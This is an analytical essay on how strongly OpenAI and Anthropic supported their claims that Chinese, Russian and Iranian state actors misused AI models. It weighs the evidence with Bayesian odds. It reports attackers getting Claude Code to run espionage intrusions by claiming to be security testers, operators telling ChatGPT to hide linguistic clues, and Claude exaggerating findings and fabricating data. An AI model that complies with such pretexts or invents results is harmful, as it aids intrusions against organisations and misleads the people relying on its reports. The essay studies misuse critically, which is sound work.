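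The overlap helps identify the intruders but not their employer. To identify the employer, OpenAI relied on the use of Chinese and on the targets: Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Communist Party. It wrote that the users showed "hallmarks consistent with cyber operations conducted to service PRC intelligence requirements", which is weaker than saying Chinese intelligence gave the orders. Proofpoint likewise uses the term "China-aligned". If the security firms inferred the link to China from the same choice of targets, their agreement about the sponsor adds less than their evidence about the phishing.

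The users also looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. Other providers' reports can sometimes fill such gaps. In a separate case in the same October report, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting made the connection possible, but the connection did not identify a sponsor.

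### Russia and Iran

OpenAI used a slightly stronger phrase in August 2026, when *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. Most of their posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia.

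Some of the evidence was public. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase probably came from a machine translation. This suggests that the author spoke a Slavic language but does not show where they were, since Israel has a large Russian-speaking population. OpenAI named no government sponsor. It said a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but it could not determine how they were related to the users in Russia.

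The institute denied the allegations, saying it "strongly rejects" an article in *Le Monde* based on OpenAI's findings (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* supports OpenAI's account with the council's own knowledge that the website listed at least three of its current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. It relies on OpenAI for the claim that the operators were in Russia.

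OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that targeted Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for an unidentified superior. These reports show that the operators answered to someone, but not that the superior was a government official. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific threat actor but saw possible connections to Politology, the network in the case of the two invoices (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

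*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes the basis for those connections. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and about Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. They also took credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, such as a made-up story that Argentina's President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

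Those claims of credit are weak evidence, because the operators were known to exaggerate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. They may only have read about the dog collars in the news. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations.

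The evidence that Politology itself works for the Russian state is much stronger. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, examined 1,431 leaked pages of internal documents, including campaign plans, budgets and airline tickets, and reported that the SVR had taken over Politology. But this evidence is relevant to Dark Clark only if Dark Clark was part of Politology, which OpenAI could not confirm.

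The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets. Its operators wrote prompts mainly in Persian and used VPNs. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial company's campaign for hire, but it could not identify the company. The client could have been a government or someone else. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presented the report as an example of how "state actors" exploit AI, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made about either operation.

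### How much a clue is worth

Evidence about a user's country may not help determine whether the user has a state sponsor. Suppose an AI company has already traced an operator to China and wants to know whether the state tasked the work, meaning directed or paid for it. The analysts start at even odds, 1 to 1. For each clue, they estimate how many times as likely it would be with state tasking as without, and multiply the odds by that number.

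The operator writes in Chinese and keeps Beijing office hours. A contractor with private clients or a criminal in China would do the same, so this evidence has a multiplier of 1 and leaves the odds of state direction even. The analysts then notice the operator's interest in exile groups and foreign diplomats, who are valuable to an intelligence service but not to most criminals. They judge such targets three times as likely if the state is directing the operator. The odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. US intelligence analysts would call that "likely", but about a quarter of accusations made at that probability would be wrong.

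The answer also depends on the starting odds. If the analysts had started at 1 to 4, because most such operators turn out to be criminals, the same evidence from the targets would have raised the odds only to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

To be much more confident, the analysts need evidence that a criminal or private contractor would rarely have. Suppose the operator uploads what looks like a ministry order containing non-public internal details. If the analysts think this is eight times as likely under state tasking as without it, even after allowing for forgery, the odds of state tasking rise from 3:1 to 24:1, or 96 per cent. If the order only repeats the list of targets, the multiplier should be smaller, because the analysts have already counted that list.

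Prompts can also be more credible when later events match them. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* describes a user from OpenAI's February 2026 report whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user recorded a plan to fake a dissident's death with a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and false rumours with matching details later appeared on Chinese-language platforms. The match makes it less likely that the user was just boasting, though it doesn't show who approved the plan.

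Stronger evidence of state tasking usually comes from outside the AI company's records. It might be a payment from a government account, an intercepted order, or leaked budgets and staff files like Politology's. The company can use such evidence if one of its own records, such as an email address or an invoice, matches a person named there.

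## How well supported were Anthropic's claims about Chinese and Russian state hackers?

In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, of using its Claude models to attack companies and government agencies. In September 2026 it described a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006. Anthropic expressed more confidence about the Chinese group but published far better evidence about the Russian operation.

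| | GTG-1002 (China, 2025) | GTG-20006 (Russia, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "High" in the announcement, none in the full report | None |
| Stated reasons | None | A Russian-speaking operator, tradecraft and targets |
| Indicators | None | Yes, plus the names of seven malicious tools |
| Link to a known group | None | Midnight Blizzard |
| Outside support | None cited | Microsoft, which had worked with Anthropic |

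### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run software, after telling it they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

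In its web announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report of the same title, as first published, gives no confidence level and just calls the attackers "a Chinese state-sponsored group", as if Anthropic had observed this directly. Anthropic edited the announcement the next day, but the edits it lists, an extra link and a correction about the speed of the attack, don't concern the attribution.

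Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That is hard to reconcile with high confidence, which under ODNI's 2018 guide meant that investigators saw no viable alternative. The phrase may only be loose wording, since the report's introduction also uses it for state-linked groups in general. But Anthropic doesn't explain the change, so readers can't tell whether it has become less sure. The September report also mentions a previously reported "GTG-10002". This is presumably the same group's name with an extra digit, which makes the group harder to track.

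The bigger problem is that Anthropic gave no reasons for linking the attackers to China. It spent 13 pages on how the attack worked but didn't mention the language of the prompts, the attackers' working hours, their network addresses or how they paid.

Some details could support Anthropic's claim that the Chinese state was behind the operation. Anthropic calls the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The attackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams for longer operations. These details would fit a Russian or American spy agency as well as a Chinese one, and criminals also sell access to each other. The targets included technology companies and banks, which interest many governments and some criminals. Unlike Mandiant in 2013, Anthropic didn't discuss any alternative explanation.

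Anthropic may well have had good evidence in its account records. It has a legitimate interest in hiding how it detects misuse, but that doesn't fully explain why it left that evidence out. OpenAI regularly publishes clues such as the language of the prompts, which reveal little about its methods.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, criticises Anthropic for omitting indicators of compromise. Defenders need these to check their own networks, and could do so with the advisory on Chinese espionage that CISA and its foreign partners had recently issued. The omission also weakens the attribution, because other security firms can't compare the indicators with their records of known Chinese groups.

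The article also questions how remarkable the AI's role was, given that programmers already use Claude Code to be more productive. Anthropic bases its estimate of the AI's share of the work partly on the pace of the requests. Its announcement originally gave that pace as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work. These are reasons to doubt how much the AI did on its own, but they don't help establish who directed the hackers.

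It was reasonable to leave out some indicators. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, so publishing the tools' file hashes might have caused the kind of false alarms that followed Grizzly Steppe. This is a weaker excuse for withholding network addresses. The attackers had dedicated machines for running commands and a callback system that told them when an attack had worked. Anthropic probably saw some of these systems' addresses, because Claude was operating the tools. A dated list would have let other organisations search their logs for the same addresses.

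Anthropic also notified authorities and industry partners privately, and shared information with affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. This helps the victims it knew about, but not anyone the group attacked using another company's model, since Anthropic can only see the use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't report that any of the parties it informed reached the same conclusion about China, so the private notices don't corroborate its claim.

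China denied any involvement, according to The Express Tribune. The headline of The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) describes China as "refuting" the claim, though a denial alone doesn't disprove it. Governments tend to deny such accusations whether or not they are true, so the denial barely changes how likely the claim is to be true.

### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

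Anthropic published much more about GTG-20006. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group targeted people's WhatsApp accounts too, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

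These targets are better evidence of a sponsor than GTG-1002's, because few parties other than Russia would put so much work into targeting Ukrainian drones and officials. Some of the other victims are weaker evidence of Russian sponsorship. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority, and a criminal could have stolen those records to sell.

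Anthropic cautiously calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", also known as Cozy Bear, which Western governments attribute to the SVR. "Consistent with" is a weak claim, since it means only that nothing contradicts the link. Anthropic gives no confidence level, but it makes a firmer claim in its summary of trends, where it calls what must be the same actor "a state espionage operator".

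The most relevant public reporting is by Microsoft (2026), which described a campaign it calls CaptiveCrunch on 31 July. Intruders had tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues in several countries, so travellers who connected could land on a phishing page or receive malware disguised as an update. Anthropic watched GTG-20006 do this through at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and says the method is the one Microsoft described. Microsoft also found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", which is probably the same program as the "CloudSyncSvc" in Anthropic's list of the group's malware.

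Microsoft published four domains, six network addresses and two file hashes, each with a description and the date it was first seen. It tracks the intruders as Storm-2945 and lists its reasons for considering them part of Midnight Blizzard. They resemble another part of that group, Storm-2372, which spent 2025 tricking people into approving the attackers' logins on genuine Microsoft pages. They also extract email in a similar way, approach people through messaging apps and choose similar victims. Microsoft doesn't give a confidence level either.

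Microsoft's finding provides only partly independent support for Anthropic's link to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support during this investigation", but doesn't specify which findings came from them. Anthropic may have given Microsoft information, such as details about the operators or their tools, and then cited the resulting publication in support of its own attribution, which would be partly circular. But Microsoft could see attacks on its customers' accounts and devices without help, and its comparison with Midnight Blizzard also draws on its own record of the group's earlier operations.

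A third company, the security firm ReliaQuest, provides some evidence. It disclosed the hotel activity before Microsoft did, according to The Record, and Microsoft doesn't thank it as a partner in the investigation. However, CPO Magazine describes what ReliaQuest found as a similar campaign linked to APT28, which belongs to the GRU, not the SVR. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an APT28 operation it had exposed in April, but still attributed CaptiveCrunch to Midnight Blizzard. The evidence for Russia is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular Russian agency, as it was after the DNC breach.

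### Other state ties in the September report

Anthropic can grade its confidence in its claims, as it did in the report's surveillance cases. One user in China tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units. Anthropic assessed with low confidence that this was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an agency acting directly. In another case, a user wrote briefings about dissidents, and Anthropic followed good practice by grading two judgements separately. It had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients.

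Anthropic was also highly confident that two units using Claude were associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both built tools for a shared case-management system that stored people's national ID numbers, beliefs and criminal records, and Anthropic found evidence of tasks assigned by senior officials. This is much stronger evidence of state direction than anything Anthropic published about GTG-1002, because private criminals rarely work on government case systems. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's description of what it saw.

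Anthropic was also willing to reject a state tie. A team in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones and claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and other sources. Anthropic could not verify the funding and concluded that the team members were freelancers, not a state entity.

The hardest case to classify is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates at a university there. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about fifty organisations and ran an automated search for unknown flaws in security products. It also had thirteen AI agents that collected public material on a schedule, including US military publications, and other software that turned this material into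 reports in the style of an intelligence service.

Anthropic calls this "a sustained espionage operation" and describes the collected material as "aligned with state intelligence priorities", but it rightly doesn't claim that the Chinese government directed or paid for the work. Living in Changsha and studying computing aren't evidence of a state sponsor, and students who want jobs in offensive security have their own reasons to build an impressive collection of exploits. Anthropic also reports that the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. But being a student doesn't rule out state work, since China's security services also use private contractors. Evidence of a client would help settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't mention any.

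### Sophistication as a clue

In the September report, Anthropic tells investigators that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It argues that AI now does much of the work that used to require a large team with specialist skills. Analysts have long narrowed down suspects by considering what resources an attack required, as they did with Stuxnet.

The number of targets doesn't show that a government was involved. Anthropic's best example of this is GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude through stolen access keys in the spring of 2026. They targeted 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets and a handful of successes. The comparison is rough, because a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology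 company, and the hacktivist may have had better models.

This undermines the most natural argument that a state sponsored GTG-1002, which rests on the campaign's scale and coordination. Suppose analysts start at even odds and consider such a campaign four times as likely to come from a state as from anyone else. The probability of a state sponsor is then 80 per cent. If AI has made such campaigns so easy that they are only 1.5 times as likely to come from a state, the probability is 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but scale and coordination are weaker evidence of a state sponsor if AI makes them easier for others to achieve. Even the 80 per cent is the probability of sponsorship by some state, not by China in particular.

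Anthropic's claim about autonomy further weakens the argument. If Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, the campaign didn't need many people, so its scale is poor evidence of a large organisation. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now carry out attacks of this kind.

In fairness to Anthropic, scale was probably a better clue to state backing in September 2025 than it was a year later. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework for directing Claude, whereas by 2026 anyone could download tools such as PentAGI that did much of the same job. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and new, so they show that small groups can work at this scale but not how many do. And AI hasn't made every resource easy to get, such as a set of centrifuges for testing.

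Anthropic doesn't always follow its own advice. The September report also covers a user in China who researched American microwave weapons. Anthropic concluded that this user "employed state-grade tradecraft", citing the breadth and sophistication of the research, though Claude had helped with it. The user also had Claude draft briefings for restricted circulation to senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders, which was better evidence.

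Anthropic says intent is now the main difference between state hackers and criminals. That may be true, but analysts still have to infer intent, usually from who the victims are and what the hackers do with the stolen data. An extortion demand suggests a criminal, but without one, the hacker may be a spy or a criminal who hasn't yet found a buyer for the data.

### The US advisory on model copying

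Also in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made a related accusation against Chinese AI companies in an advisory about distillation, which means training an AI model on a stronger model's answers. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they call such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

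China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, as KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. The dispute is therefore about whether the conduct is wrong as well as whether it happened.

Anthropic's September report also covers distillation, and the agencies' advisory gives it official support on that subject. But the agencies may not be fully independent of the AI companies, because the companies hold the records of who queried their models.

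The advisory doesn't support the accusation about GTG-1002. It concerns copying by companies that want better products, not hackers breaking into government agencies. Its only claim about the Chinese state is that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than sponsorship.
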